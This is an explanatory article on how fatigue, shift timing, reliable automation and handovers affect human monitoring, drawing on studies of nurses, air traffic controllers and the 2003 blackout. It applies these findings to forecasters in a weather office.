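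Jing and colleagues gave the test in a quiet room about 50 metres from the ward, so no patient or telephone distracted the nurses. The results therefore leave out the effect of immediate workload but still include any tiredness from a busy shift. The walk and the change of scene may also have revived the nurses a little, so they could have been less alert at the bedside than in the test.

### Night shifts and quick returns

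A similar study in Melbourne is more informative about time of day. For *The Impact of Shift Work on Sleep, Alertness and Performance* (2019), Ganesan, Magee and colleagues recruited 52 intensive care nurses and doctors, 35 of whom took a five-minute reaction test near the start, middle and end of their shifts. The researchers compared a day shift, the first night shift in a run, and the third, fourth or fifth night shift.

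On both nights, reactions slowed from the start of the shift to the middle and again from the middle to the end, while on the day shift they stayed fairly level. Participants had been awake for almost 13 hours when the first night shift began, compared with two and a half before the day shift, and they then had to work through the low point of the body clock. A shortage of sleep the day before doesn't explain the difference, because they had slept 8.2 hours in the 24 hours before the first night shift and only 5.7 before the day shift. If hours at work were the main cause, the day shift should have produced a similar decline, although the nurses' day shift was shorter (eight and a half hours against ten and a half).

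Ganesan and colleagues also estimated each person's body-clock time by measuring a breakdown product of melatonin, a hormone that peaks during the biological night, in their urine. On night shifts, people did worse on tests taken closer to that peak. The correlations were moderate, between 0.30 and 0.39 for reaction times and lapses. Tests nearest the peak also tended to come later in the shift, when people had been awake for longer, so the correlations don't isolate the effect of the body clock. The forced desynchrony experiments are better evidence of that effect.

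People felt sleepier at the end of the first night than at the end of a later one, but their reactions were equally slow on both. They may have rated the first night harshly because they were dreading the run of nights. Ganesan and colleagues also suggest that people lose track of their own impairment as sleep loss accumulates. Relying on staff to report when they are tired may therefore be unsafe, since a forecaster who feels she has adapted by her fourth night may be no quicker than she was on the first.

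The same hospital also rostered quick returns, in which a nurse finishes an evening shift at 21:30 and starts a day shift at 07:00. Wrist monitors recorded that people slept an average of 5.2 hours in that nine-and-a-half-hour break, compared with 5.8 hours between two day shifts, a difference that could be due to chance. In their sleep diaries, people reported 5.7 hours compared with 6.7, a statistically significant difference.

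Ganesan and colleagues recommend avoiding quick returns, such as a day shift straight after an evening shift. The advice is sensible, but it is based on how long people slept, not on whether they missed signals. At the start of the day shift, people who had worked the evening before felt no sleepier than those who had worked the previous day. A weather office could check whether the person who arrives at six to relieve a tired colleague has slept only five hours herself.

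### Slower answers to alarms

Reaction tests differ from real monitoring. Christopher Bonafide, a paediatrician, and his colleagues studied something closer to it by filming 551 hours of care for 100 children on one hospital unit and matching the video with the times of bedside alarms. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that the 38 nurses became a little slower to respond with each hour of their shift.

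Nurses took about seven minutes on average to respond to an alarm, but less than one minute when the alarm was actionable, meaning it signalled something nobody would want to miss. The hourly slowing applies to alarms in general, including many that needed no response, so it doesn't show that nurses took longer to reach a child in danger.

Fatigue could explain the slowing, but so could experience gained during the shift. After several hours, a nurse may have learned that one child's monitor goes off whenever he wriggles. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) found in an earlier study, *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, that nurses responded more slowly after more exposure to alarms that needed no action. They added that researchers still had to examine workload at the same time. This slowing after repeated alarms looks much like the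 rising criterion that psychologists find on long watches, and it would happen to a well-rested nurse too.

Workload clearly mattered in the video study, because nurses responsible for a single patient responded faster. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the effects of several such factors together, but it couldn't adjust for demands they didn't measure, such as extra paperwork that might come late in a shift. The video study is therefore the most realistic evidence that monitors slow down over a shift, but the quiet-room tests are stronger evidence that fatigue is the reason.

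Weather services could separate the effect of time on shift from that of time of day with records they already keep. If one office changes shifts at six and another at eight, then at seven in the morning the first has a forecaster one hour into her shift and the second has one nearing the end of hers. Comparing amendment delays at that hour, for airports with similar weather and workloads, would show the effect of a long night at the same time of day. The comparison would not show how much of that effect came from working and how much from being awake.

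### Asleep before the handover

At about five in the morning on 9 December 2022, an air traffic controller arrived at a control centre in Brisbane to take over the airspace around Cairns. The night controller was asleep across two chairs, under a blanket and wearing a headset. The screensaver was running. According to ATSB's *Air traffic controller incapacitation, Brisbane, Queensland, on 9 December 2022* (2024), the report by Australia's transport safety investigators, the relieving controller alerted the shift manager at 05:15. The manager woke the night controller and checked that there was no traffic. The two controllers then held a handover briefing, and the relieving controller took over.

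The controller's schedule over the previous few days had made sleep more likely. This was the controller's seventh night shift in nine days, and the third in a row after a shortened rest period. The controller had also slept less than usual over the previous 48 hours, and five in the morning falls within the body clock's low. There was almost nothing to do, as only one scheduled aircraft landed at Cairns and left again after two o'clock. The console recorded no activity for about 172 of the last 193 minutes.

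The ATSB lists both tiredness and very low workload among the causes, and a single case can't show how much each contributed. For a forecaster on a clear night, the combination matters more than the separate effects of tiredness and low workload. Supervisors at Airservices Australia, which runs the control centre, had guidance in writing to treat very low traffic as a high fatigue risk. But when they assessed the controller's other night shifts, they rated the risk from low traffic as low, apparently because a quiet night left more time for breaks.

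Other safeguards didn't catch the problem either. The rostering software had not flagged the shift. When investigators later ran the hours actually worked through the model Airservices used for planned rosters, the night scored 78, just under the limit of 80.4. The controller felt "moderately tired", considered that normal for a night shift and didn't report it. After the incident, the controller worked three more nights, which scored 85, 93 and 100.

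No aircraft needed help while the controller slept, so there was no change to notice and, strictly, no lapse. The controller had turned the headset and loudspeaker up to full volume, but a call that wakes someone doesn't make them alert at once. The grogginess that follows waking is called sleep inertia. In *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia*, volunteers who did nothing special to wake themselves up after a recovery night had about two more attention lapses five minutes after waking than at 55 minutes, and were still worse at 20 minutes. Anyone who sleeps until relief arrives is likely to give the briefing while still groggy.

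The ATSB couldn't establish when the controller had fallen asleep. One gap in the console log began just after 03:00 and lasted more than an hour, but the controller may have been asleep for some of it or may have had no reason to touch the console. Other controllers in the same aisle were watching their own airspace, and the aisle had no manager overnight. The sleep came to light at 05:15 because someone had come to take over the desk. If an office recorded the hour at which colleagues found people asleep, the records would show a cluster at shift change even if people slept just as often at 04:00.

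## Do people watch reliable automation less when they are busy?

A forecaster can miss fog even when she is well rested and only an hour into her shift. At a quarter past six, she has forecasts to write for ten airports, the phone is ringing, and the software has been right about the river airport every morning for a month. To check the software, she must interrupt work that somebody is waiting for and look at a forecast that is almost certainly right.

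Psychologists call it automation complacency when people check an automated system less often than its possible failures warrant. Most of the experiments study how people divide limited visual attention between several tasks, rather than the laziness or smugness that the word "complacency" suggests.

### Three tasks on one screen

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the best-known experiments in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer. In one window, they used a joystick to steer a drifting target back to the centre. In another, they pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of the tanks at a set level. In a third, software monitored the engine gauges for them.

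Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had already described the version with all three tasks in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992). Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges shifted away from its normal position. When the software caught the fault, a red light came on and the software corrected the pointer within four seconds. When it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault cleared by itself. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the steering and the fuel. They also warned participants that the software wasn't completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

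For some participants, the software always caught the same share of faults, either 14 of every 16 (87.5%) or nine of every 16 (56.25%). For the others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions.

In the first ten minutes, the difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance. In every ten-minute block after that, people with the changeable software caught more of its failures than people with the steady software did. The changeable-software group was soon catching over 80%, while the other group's rate stayed low. The averages usually quoted for the experiment are 82% for the changeable software and 33% for the steady software. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off, so participants had to detect every fault themselves. Those who had used the steady software improved but never caught up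 with the other group.

To explain this, Parasuraman and colleagues borrowed the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form an early opinion of a device that behaves the same way every time and stop revising that opinion, but keep reassessing a device that varies. To the researchers' surprise, participants with steady software who had seven failures to catch in each block did no better or worse than those who had two. This version of the experiment had only 24 participants, so the subgroups were too small to rule out a modest difference.

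In the other version, people had only the gauges to watch, and they detected failures very efficiently whether the software's reliability was steady or changeable. This suggests that people missed failures because of competing work rather than boredom with the gauges. However, the comparison is between two experiments, and people who watched only the gauges may have done too well for any difference between steady and changeable reliability to show.

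*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) tested workload more directly by having all 96 participants work under both low and high load. They monitored several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable, and caught fewer failures when the load was high. They also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, which put something on the screen to examine. In a forecast office, a miss would be fog that the comparison program never flags, and a false alarm would be a flagged disagreement that doesn't exist.

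Sixteen faults in ten minutes is far more than a forecaster would expect on a night of airport forecasts. In 1996 Robert Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a half-hour session, early for some people and late for others. People were more likely to miss the failure when it came late, and also when they had other tasks to do. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a forecaster's night in how rarely the automation failed, but its weakness is that each participant supplied only one hit or miss.

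Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 people who weren't pilots and also found more complacency when the automation was constantly and highly reliable. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the field, concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. According to the review, both experts and beginners show it, and simple practice doesn't cure it. The finding about experts matters for weather offices because most of the people in the experiments described here had never done the job they were simulating.

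### The price of a look

People tend to look at a display more often when they expect to see something new there, when it stands out, and when looking takes little effort. A forecaster has little reason to expect anything new from an automated forecast that is nearly always right. Checking it also takes more effort when she is busy, because she has to leave a half-written forecast and find her place again afterwards.

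Suppose no flag is working and the forecaster has to find changes by checking the airport herself. If she checks every five minutes and the fog can arrive at any moment, she sees it up to five minutes late, or two and a half minutes late on average. If she checks every 20 minutes, the average delay rises to ten minutes. The table assumes that each check takes 20 seconds.

| Time between checks | Time spent checking, per hour | Average delay before she sees the change | Longest delay |
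|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |

She saves three minutes an hour, but the average delay becomes four times as long. The result may seem better to her than those figures suggest, because she saves the time every hour and the longer delay matters only on mornings when fog arrives.

The same arithmetic applies to the gauge experiment, where each fault lasted ten seconds. Someone who looked at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch one fault in three, and someone who looked every 12 seconds would catch five in six. Those rates are close to the averages for the steady and the changeable software, respectively. If a single look were enough to spot a fault, the whole gap between the groups could come from one group waiting 18 seconds longer between looks. Fog lasts much longer than ten seconds, so in a forecast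 office the same habit would usually lead to a late amendment rather than the miss recorded in the simulator.

Busy people rarely check at even intervals, so they take longer on average to notice a change than they would if they spaced the same number of checks evenly. If a forecaster checks every five minutes for 90 minutes, except for one 45-minute stretch when she is writing, she leaves ten gaps with an average length of nine minutes. Ten equal gaps would give an average delay of 4.5 minutes. But her long gap takes up half of the 90 minutes, so a change is as likely to begin then as in all the short gaps together. Changes in the long gap go unnoticed for 22.5 minutes on average and the rest for 2.5, which gives an overall average of 12.5 minutes. A colleague who checks every 20 minutes without fail would have an average delay of 10 minutes, with fewer than half as many checks.

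For gaps of different lengths, the general formula is:

average delay = (sum of the squared gaps) ÷ (2 × sum of the gaps)

Squaring the gaps between checks gives the longest gap the most weight. Very long delays also accounted for most of the slowing in the Federal Aviation Administration's radar experiment. An office that wanted to know how well it watched its forecasts under pressure would learn more by looking for the longest gaps than by counting the checks.

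### Where people look

Detection scores can't show whether someone looked and failed to notice a fault or never looked, so researchers need eye tracking to tell which happened. In *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey tracked the eyes of 65 engineering students using a newer version of the flight simulator. This time the software only raised an alarm, and the student had to find the faulty gauge and reset it. For the first four groups, the alarm never sounded without a fault, but it missed some faults, and the number it missed differed by group. A fifth group had no alarm.

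Students with the two best alarms spent a smaller share of their time looking at the gauges and a larger share on the steering. Those with the worst alarm looked at the gauges about as much as students who had no alarm, and their steering, which had been the best of any group, no longer was. The gauges' share of separate looks didn't differ reliably between the groups, so students with good alarms may have saved time by looking more briefly, which an explanation based only on longer intervals between checks leaves out.

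The counts below follow from the percentages that Onnasch and colleagues give and the 13 students in each group. The last column assumes that students dealt with every fault the alarm signalled.

| Faults the alarm announced | Silent faults in the whole group | Silent faults that students caught | Share of all faults that nobody caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 195 | 146 (75%) | 7.9% |
| 75% | 156 | 110 (71%) | 7.4% |
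| 87.5% | 78 | 45 (58%) | 5.3% |
| 93.75% | 39 | 20 (51%) | 3.0% |

In the third column, the share of silent faults that people caught falls as the alarm improves. The decline wasn't statistically significant, partly because a student with the best alarm had only three silent faults to catch in the entire session. Better alarms left so few silent faults that fewer escaped in total, as the last column shows: 19 in the group with the best alarm and 49 in the group with the worst. A manager who compared alarms only by the share of silent faults people caught would therefore choose the worst alarm.

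The students who looked less underestimated how reliable their alarm was. Those with the 93.75% reliable alarm guessed about 87%, and those with the 87.5% reliable alarm guessed 80%. They still shifted their gaze to other work, so too much trust can't be the whole explanation.

Participants in the 2019 experiment spread their looking fairly evenly over displays with different reliability, and the share of failures they detected hardly changed from one display to another. The study designs may explain some of the difference from Onnasch's results. Each of Onnasch's students dealt with one alarm and could settle into a routine with it, whereas the 2019 participants would have had the extra work of remembering which of several displays to distrust. The evidence that busy people catch fewer failures is stronger than the evidence that they neglect reliable displays in particular. A forecaster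 with ten airports may look less at all of them, including the two where the software does badly.

### Complacent or sensible?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how researchers had been using the word "complacency". Someone with several things to watch will miss some failures even if she divides her time perfectly, and she should spend little of that time on a system that rarely fails. A missed failure therefore doesn't by itself prove that she was complacent. To prove that, a researcher must first work out how often a good monitor would look and then show that she looked less often.

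A simplified version of that calculation needs three quantities. Let *c* be the price of one check, *r* the number of changes per minute that need action, and *h* the harm done by each minute of delay. Checking every *T* minutes costs *c*/*T* per minute. Each change waits *T*/2 minutes on average, so delay costs *rhT*/2 per minute. Short intervals make the first cost large and long intervals make the second cost large. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

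T = √(2c ÷ rh)

Because of the square root, a sensible person adjusts less than one might guess. If five minutes is the right interval on a slack night and other work doubles the burden of a check, the right interval becomes about seven minutes. Twenty minutes would be right only if the burden rose sixteenfold, or if it quadrupled and changes also became four times rarer. Around dawn in the fog season, changes become more frequent just as the forecaster gets busy, so the right interval might be shorter than before.

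On this standard the early experiments give mixed evidence. People with steady software that missed seven faults per block should have looked at the gauges nearly twice as often as people whose software missed two, but their similar detection rates suggest that they didn't. That counts against the idea that they divided their time sensibly. The better performance with changeable software is harder to interpret. Averaged over the session, this software was no less reliable than the two steady versions taken together, so average reliability alone gave people no reason to check the gauges more. But they could sensibly have checked more often because the software's behaviour ten minutes earlier was a poor guide to its current behaviour.

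Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, built a fuller model of how best to divide visual attention in this kind of simulator and applied it to data others had published. In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation strayed further from that strategy at first and monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that complacency can't explain this, because complacent people should get worse as they get used to the automation.

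They have a point, but their result also shows that the participants were not ideal monitors to begin with. A more serious problem is that nobody told the participants how much harm a missed fault would do. In the original experiment, they were told to put the steering and the fuel first and to supervise the gauges as well. Without a figure for the harm, we cannot use a model to determine whether a participant who glanced at the gauges twice a minute was neglecting her duty or following her instructions.

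Better studies would record each look, use a known failure rate and state the penalty for being late. Researchers could then vary the failure rate and the penalty one at a time. A monitor who divides her time sensibly should look more often when either one rises. Researchers could also ask her how often she thinks the software fails. If her estimate is about right and she still looks too seldom given the penalty, something other than a mistaken belief about the failure rate is the cause.

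Meteorologists at the private firm Telvent DTN came to pass most of the software's drafts unedited. A log of how long each draft stayed open could help explain why, especially if the firm could compare weeks when the software did well with weeks when it did badly. If the meteorologists were just being efficient, they would have spent longer on the drafts in the bad weeks.

Even a forecaster who passes this test may check too rarely for the people who rely on her. Each check interrupts her other work, while the airline bears most of the cost of a late amendment. An interval that suits her workload can therefore be too long once we count the harm to passengers. Her amendment could then be late even though she was not complacent.

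### How much the software does

In the 1992 experiment the software found the fault and fixed it, while in the later experiment with eye tracking it only raised an alarm. Researchers call this a difference in the degree of automation. Software can gather information, analyse it, choose what to do, or do it, and the degree rises as software takes over later steps or more of each one.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three other researchers pooled 18 experiments that had compared different degrees of automation. At higher degrees, people performed better and felt less workload as long as the automation worked, but they performed worse when it failed and had poorer situation awareness. These losses were most likely when the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action.

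The two simulator experiments loosely fit that pattern. With software that caught 87.5% of faults, students who had only an alarm found 58% of the ones it missed, while participants whose software also fixed faults found a far smaller share. The sessions, instructions and warning lights all differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

In an earlier experiment with the same three tasks, Parasuraman and colleagues had software take over one task completely for ten minutes. People generally did better at the remaining tasks, though for the fuel task the gain could have been chance. The software also made occasional small errors, such as letting the target drift. When asked about these afterwards, people reported 50% of the errors in steering, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. They may have seen and forgotten some of the others, because the researchers deliberately didn't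 question them after every block.

The 2014 analysis identified a boundary that, in forecasting, falls between a program that flags a mismatch, like the one in Bakker's office in New Zealand, and one that proposes the amendment. A program that also drafted the new forecast would save time at the busiest hour, and the draft would probably be good on most mornings. But when a draft was wrong, the forecaster would have had less practice at predicting the fog and less reason to think about it before sending the forecast.

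It is uncertain how far these results apply to desk work. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) repeat the finding that more automation means less workload and a greater chance of missing failures, but they caution that the research has mostly dealt with physical control tasks, often in emergencies. Forecasters work with numbers and text, and they usually have minutes to react, while a pilot may have seconds. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that the conditions that make human oversight of AI systems effective are "yet to be understood".

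### A silent alarm in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario and left about 50 million people without electricity. In its 2004 final report, the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced much of the failure to the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in Akron. Operators there relied on software to alert them when a power line failed or a reading went outside its limits. At 14:14 the alarm function stopped working, and their screens gave no sign of the fault.

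At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned FirstEnergy about a high-voltage line that had automatically switched off and on again a few minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm for it. Between 15:05 and 15:41 three major lines sagged into trees and failed, again without an alarm. According to the task force, more than an hour passed before anyone in the control room realised that the computer system was at fault. The company's computer staff already knew that servers had failed and were trying to restart them, but they didn't check with the operators that the alarms were working again. Shortly after 16:05 another line failed, and the collapse spread too fast for anyone to stop.

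The operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was in order, which would have been correct on almost any other day. The task force noted that operators who know their alarms have failed can still keep watch by going through the data by hand, though this is slow. These operators didn't know, so they had no reason to start. They also had other work that afternoon, including trying to hold up the voltage around Cleveland, but it's unclear how much that contributed, because even an idle operator might have assumed that no alarms meant no problem.

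An hour without alarms is stronger evidence that an alarm system has crashed when alarms are usually frequent. Suppose the system has a one in a thousand chance of having crashed. On a quiet night with one alarm every ten hours, the operator would expect an hour without alarms anyway, so the chance of a crash is still about one in a thousand. On a hot afternoon that normally brings six alarms an hour, a working system would go an hour without one only about 0.25% of the time, so after such an hour the chance of a crash is about 29%.

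A forecaster is in the same position if her comparison program stops at six on a morning when fog is forming along the valley. She would expect several flags before seven, so an empty list should worry her more than a full one. But she is also writing forecasts for ten airports during that hour, and an empty list doesn't interrupt her.

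## Are errors more likely soon after a handover?

Air traffic controllers in the United States make more recorded errors in their first ten minutes at a position than in any later ten minutes. According to Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough (2008), in *En Route Operational Errors*, this has been true for years, in both towers and radar rooms and at all times of day, despite repeated attempts by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to improve the briefing that controllers give when they hand over. But a large number of early errors doesn't prove that an error is more likely in those minutes.

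Air traffic control has unusually good records of what happens after a handover. Controllers sign on when they take over a position. In the en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, software has alerted managers to errors since the mid-1980s, so the count doesn't depend on controllers reporting their own. An error here means aircraft came closer together than the rules allow because of something a controller did or failed to do. This is broader than an attention lapse because it includes wrong instructions as well as failures to notice.

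### How a controller takes over

Each en route controller looks after a block of airspace called a sector. Bailey and colleagues describe how one controller takes over a sector from another. They adapted their model from EUROCONTROL's *Integrated Task and Job Analysis of Air Traffic Controllers* (1999), which drew on interviews and observation in five European centres. Real handovers are often untidier than this idealised account.

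The incoming controller begins preparing before she reaches the desk. She uses the sector's maps and her experience of working it to recall what it normally looks like, and she reads the latest notices about it. This gives her a static picture of the sector on an ordinary day.

Then she watches her colleague work. She scans the radar and the flight data, sees what he is doing with each aircraft, and starts to guess why. Perhaps he is keeping one aircraft low so that another can climb above it.

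He now gives her a spoken briefing, which the centre records. It includes aircraft waiting in a holding pattern, aircraft that have permission to leave but aren't yet airborne, and agreements with neighbouring sectors. She uses it to correct her guesses. The FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) acknowledges that people differ in what they cover in these briefings and how, so the amount of information she gets varies.

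The incoming controller also has to understand the outgoing controller's plan, which the radar doesn't show. The outgoing controller may have let two aircraft converge because he means to turn one of them within the next ten minutes.

Next she works out what the sector would look like in a few minutes if he carried on as he is, and whether any aircraft would come too close. If she finds a conflict that he didn't mention, she points it out, and they decide whether to resolve it before or after she takes over. She adopts his plan or replaces it with her own only after this check, and then accepts the position. He is supposed to stay and check that all is well, but usually stays for less than 30 seconds.

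In a quiet sector, all of this may take only a few moments. Bailey and colleagues warn against judging a handover by its length, because some people think faster than others and some traffic needs little thought.

### The shortcut

In the model, a handover can also go wrong when a controller who knows the sector well arrives with a strong general feel for it and takes over straight after the briefing. She has heard every item but hasn't worked out what her colleague meant to do next. The problem appears later, when a turn he had planned is due and nobody makes it.

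Something similar could happen in the invented weather office from earlier, where shifts change at six. Suppose the outgoing forecaster saw at 05:53 that the air was close to saturation, and planned to check the airport camera every few minutes from six o'clock. A recording of the briefing would show that she told her replacement the valley was close to fog, but she didn't mention the camera checks. He has worked there for twelve years and knows that on most September mornings the fog doesn't form, so he treats the remark as background and starts on the next set of forecasts. When the camera shows fog at 06:05, neither of them is looking, and the earliest warning he can get is the flag at 06:12.

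This is why Bailey and Scarborough (2007), in *Position Transfers in en Route Air Traffic Control*, argue that a spoken briefing can't by itself guarantee that either controller has an accurate mental picture. If the outgoing controller has misread the traffic, even a clear and complete briefing passes the mistake on.

The FAA tells its flight service specialists to settle any unresolved questions before they accept a position. This is good advice for people who are aware of the gaps in their knowledge, but someone who relies on her feel for the job is unlikely to have any questions.

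### What the error records contain

Bailey and colleagues examined all 1,965 en route errors from June 2001 to June 2004 that had a severity rating. Investigators had filled in a form about the causes of each error, and they marked the relief briefing as a factor in 455 cases, or 23%.

Investigators marked a loss of situation awareness in 1,375 errors, meaning that the controller failed to detect something on the radar, understand it or predict what would happen next. The two groups have 318 errors in common.

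| Minutes since signing on | Errors linked to the briefing | Errors with lost situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 95 | 246 |
| 11–20 | 69 | 220 |
| 21–30 | 73 | 209 |
| 31–40 | 63 | 188 |
| 41–50 | 56 | 166 |
| 51–60 | 28 | 114 |
| More than 60 | 71 | 232 |
| Total | 455 | 1,375 |

The first ten minutes after a controller signs on account for 21% of the briefing-linked errors, more than any later ten-minute period. Bailey and colleagues had expected this, but they were puzzled that the rest declined so slowly, much as errors of every kind did. A bad briefing should cause most of its errors soon afterwards, so it is hard to see how it could have contributed to 71 errors more than an hour after the controller signed on.

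One likely explanation is that many of the 455 cases had little to do with the briefing. Experienced controllers told the researchers that investigators commonly note any departure from procedure, even one that didn't cause the error. A controller who skipped the checklist and misheard a pilot 50 minutes later could therefore count as a briefing case.

The official figures for earlier years are just as hard to trust. Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues (2006), in *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature*, give the share of en route errors caused directly by relief briefings as 0.89% in 1979 and zero in 1980. An annual report from 2003, which covered more than en route centres, put the share of errors in which briefings played a part at 12%. Handovers can hardly have got that much worse, and a change in how people fill in the form is a more plausible explanation.

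Investigators had recorded what went wrong in only 30 of the 455 briefings. Bailey and colleagues searched the written summaries for more reasons, with help from eight controllers with at least 15 years' experience. Only 74 summaries mentioned the briefing, and the search raised the number of errors with usable detail to 37. The table counts 39 reasons because some errors had more than one.

| What went wrong | First 10 minutes | Minutes 11–20 | Later | Total |
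|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming controller didn't use what the briefing had covered | 9 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Outgoing controller gave an incomplete briefing | 5 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Controller didn't use the checklist | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Other | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 8 | 11 | 39 |

Bailey and colleagues report that unused information came up almost twice as often as an incomplete briefing in the first ten minutes (nine cases to five), and that the order reversed in the next ten. The numbers are too small to support either finding. If each of the 14 early cases were equally likely to be either controller's fault, a split at least this uneven would occur about 42% of the time. Over the whole period, the two faults were about equally common. The early difference of four cases is weak grounds for training only incoming staff.

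About half of the 39 reasons relate to errors in the first ten minutes, compared with 21% of all briefing-linked errors. The cases with detail probably lean towards early errors, because an investigator is more likely to write about a briefing that ended five minutes before the error than about one that ended fifty minutes before. The difference therefore doesn't show that genuine briefing failures cluster early, although they may.

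### How many controllers were still at their desks?

A more basic problem, which affects all 1,965 errors, is that far more controllers reach their fifth minute at a position than their fiftieth, so there are more chances to make an error early on. To turn counts into rates, a researcher needs the exposure, which is the time or number of occasions when an error could have occurred.

Suppose 100 controllers each start a turn at a position. Half leave after 30 minutes and the rest stay for an hour. The risk stays constant throughout the hour at one error for every 500 minutes of work, which is far higher than in reality but keeps the numbers simple.

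| | First 30 minutes | Next 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers working | 100 | 50 |
| Total minutes worked | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Expected errors | 6 | 3 |
| Errors per 500 minutes | 1 | 1 |

There are twice as many errors in the first half-hour, but no controller is more likely to make one then. A chart of errors by time on position would slope downwards, as the real charts do.

Bailey and colleagues couldn't find out how long controllers normally stayed at a position, so they couldn't calculate error rates. If the risk never changed during a turn, the counts of errors with lost situation awareness would imply that controllers worked 89% as many minutes in total in the second ten minutes of their turns as in the first ten, 67% as many in the fifth ten and 46% as many in the sixth. That decline is easy to believe, because the controllers' contract normally entitled them to a break after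 two hours at most, and many turns must have been shorter.

To explain the fall in briefing-linked errors, working time would have to drop more sharply, to 73% of its initial level in the second ten minutes. That seems unlikely unless very short turns are common. Bailey and colleagues think they might be, and suggest avoiding unnecessary handovers by controllers who have been at a position for ten minutes or less. But these errors could also fall because investigators are more ready to blame a briefing when it is recent.

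The risk could even be lower just after a handover. If controllers worked only 60% as many minutes in the second ten minutes as in the first ten, but had 89% as many errors with lost awareness, their error rate would be about one and a half times as high in the second ten. The same counts therefore fit a higher, lower or unchanged risk just after a handover. Bailey and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the high share of early errors is probably due to a breakdown in controllers' thinking. That goes further than their evidence allows, as their own remarks on the missing data on time worked make clear.

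In a review of controllers' errors from 1997 to 2000, cited by Schroeder and colleagues, 9% occurred in the first five minutes at a position, 18% in the first ten and 35% in the first 20. The errors were therefore spread almost evenly, with 9% in each of the first two five-minute periods and 17% in the next ten minutes. Few controllers can have left within ten minutes, so exposure probably changed little between the first five minutes and the next five. If taking over briefly made errors much more likely, the first five minutes should have had a larger share, so these figures hint that it doesn't. However, controllers may be extra careful just after taking over, which would hide some of the risk.

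A better test would use only turns that lasted at least 20 minutes, so that exposure was the same in the first and second ten minutes. If those turns had 95 errors in the first ten minutes and 69 in the second, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. If the counts were 246 and 220, chance would produce such a gap nearly one time in four.

For forecasters, exposure should be measured by the number of weather changes that called for an amendment, not by minutes, because an amendment can only be late if one was needed. An office that changes shifts at six, when valley fog is forming, will have many late amendments soon after handover even if its incoming forecasters are as quick as any others. Dividing the number of late amendments in each half-hour after handover by the number of changes that needed one in that half-hour would remove this effect.

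### A poor briefing, a busy sector or an unfinished picture

Even if sign-on records were to show a higher error rate in the first ten minutes after a handover, they wouldn't show why. The briefing might have been poor, or the controller might have taken over at a busy time. Even with a good briefing and light traffic, she might have needed several minutes to build up situation awareness.

Most early errors have no recorded link to the briefing. Roughly one error in six happens in the first ten minutes, which would be about 330 of the 1,965, and investigators linked 95 of those to the relief. In a 1995 survey cited by Schroeder and colleagues, fewer than 10% of controllers and supervisors named relief briefings among the main reasons for errors. However, investigators can check a recording for what the outgoing controller said, but not for whether the incoming one understood the plan, so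 they may not detect handovers that failed through the shortcut.

The evidence on traffic mostly suggests that early errors are not caused by taking over at a busy time. If they were, they should involve more aircraft than later errors, but Schroeder and colleagues found that traffic in the error database was fairly constant regardless of how long the controller had been on position. However, the number of aircraft is only a rough measure of difficulty, since a few that are climbing and crossing can demand more attention than many flying level in a line.

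The totals combine two kinds of handover. Of the 74 written summaries that mentioned the briefing, 61 described one controller replacing another or taking on a colleague's work, and 13 described controllers dividing the work because one of them was overloaded. Replacements usually happened when traffic was light enough, and none of the summaries mentioned outside pressure to hurry. Dividing the work was often rushed, typically because the controller or supervisor had waited too long. Yet 27 of the 61 errors after a replacement came in the first ten minutes, compared with 2 of the 13 after the work was divided.

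The timing of the errors may be misleading, although it seems to suggest that calm handovers produce the early ones. Time is counted from when the responsible controller signed on, and a controller who gets help after working for 40 minutes presumably doesn't sign on again. If she makes an error two minutes after handing over part of her sector, it is recorded at 42 minutes. Rushed handovers may therefore account for some of the briefing-linked errors that seemed to come too late. A weather office has the same kind of handover when thunderstorms arrive and a second forecaster takes half of the airports, and a log of shift changes alone would not show it.

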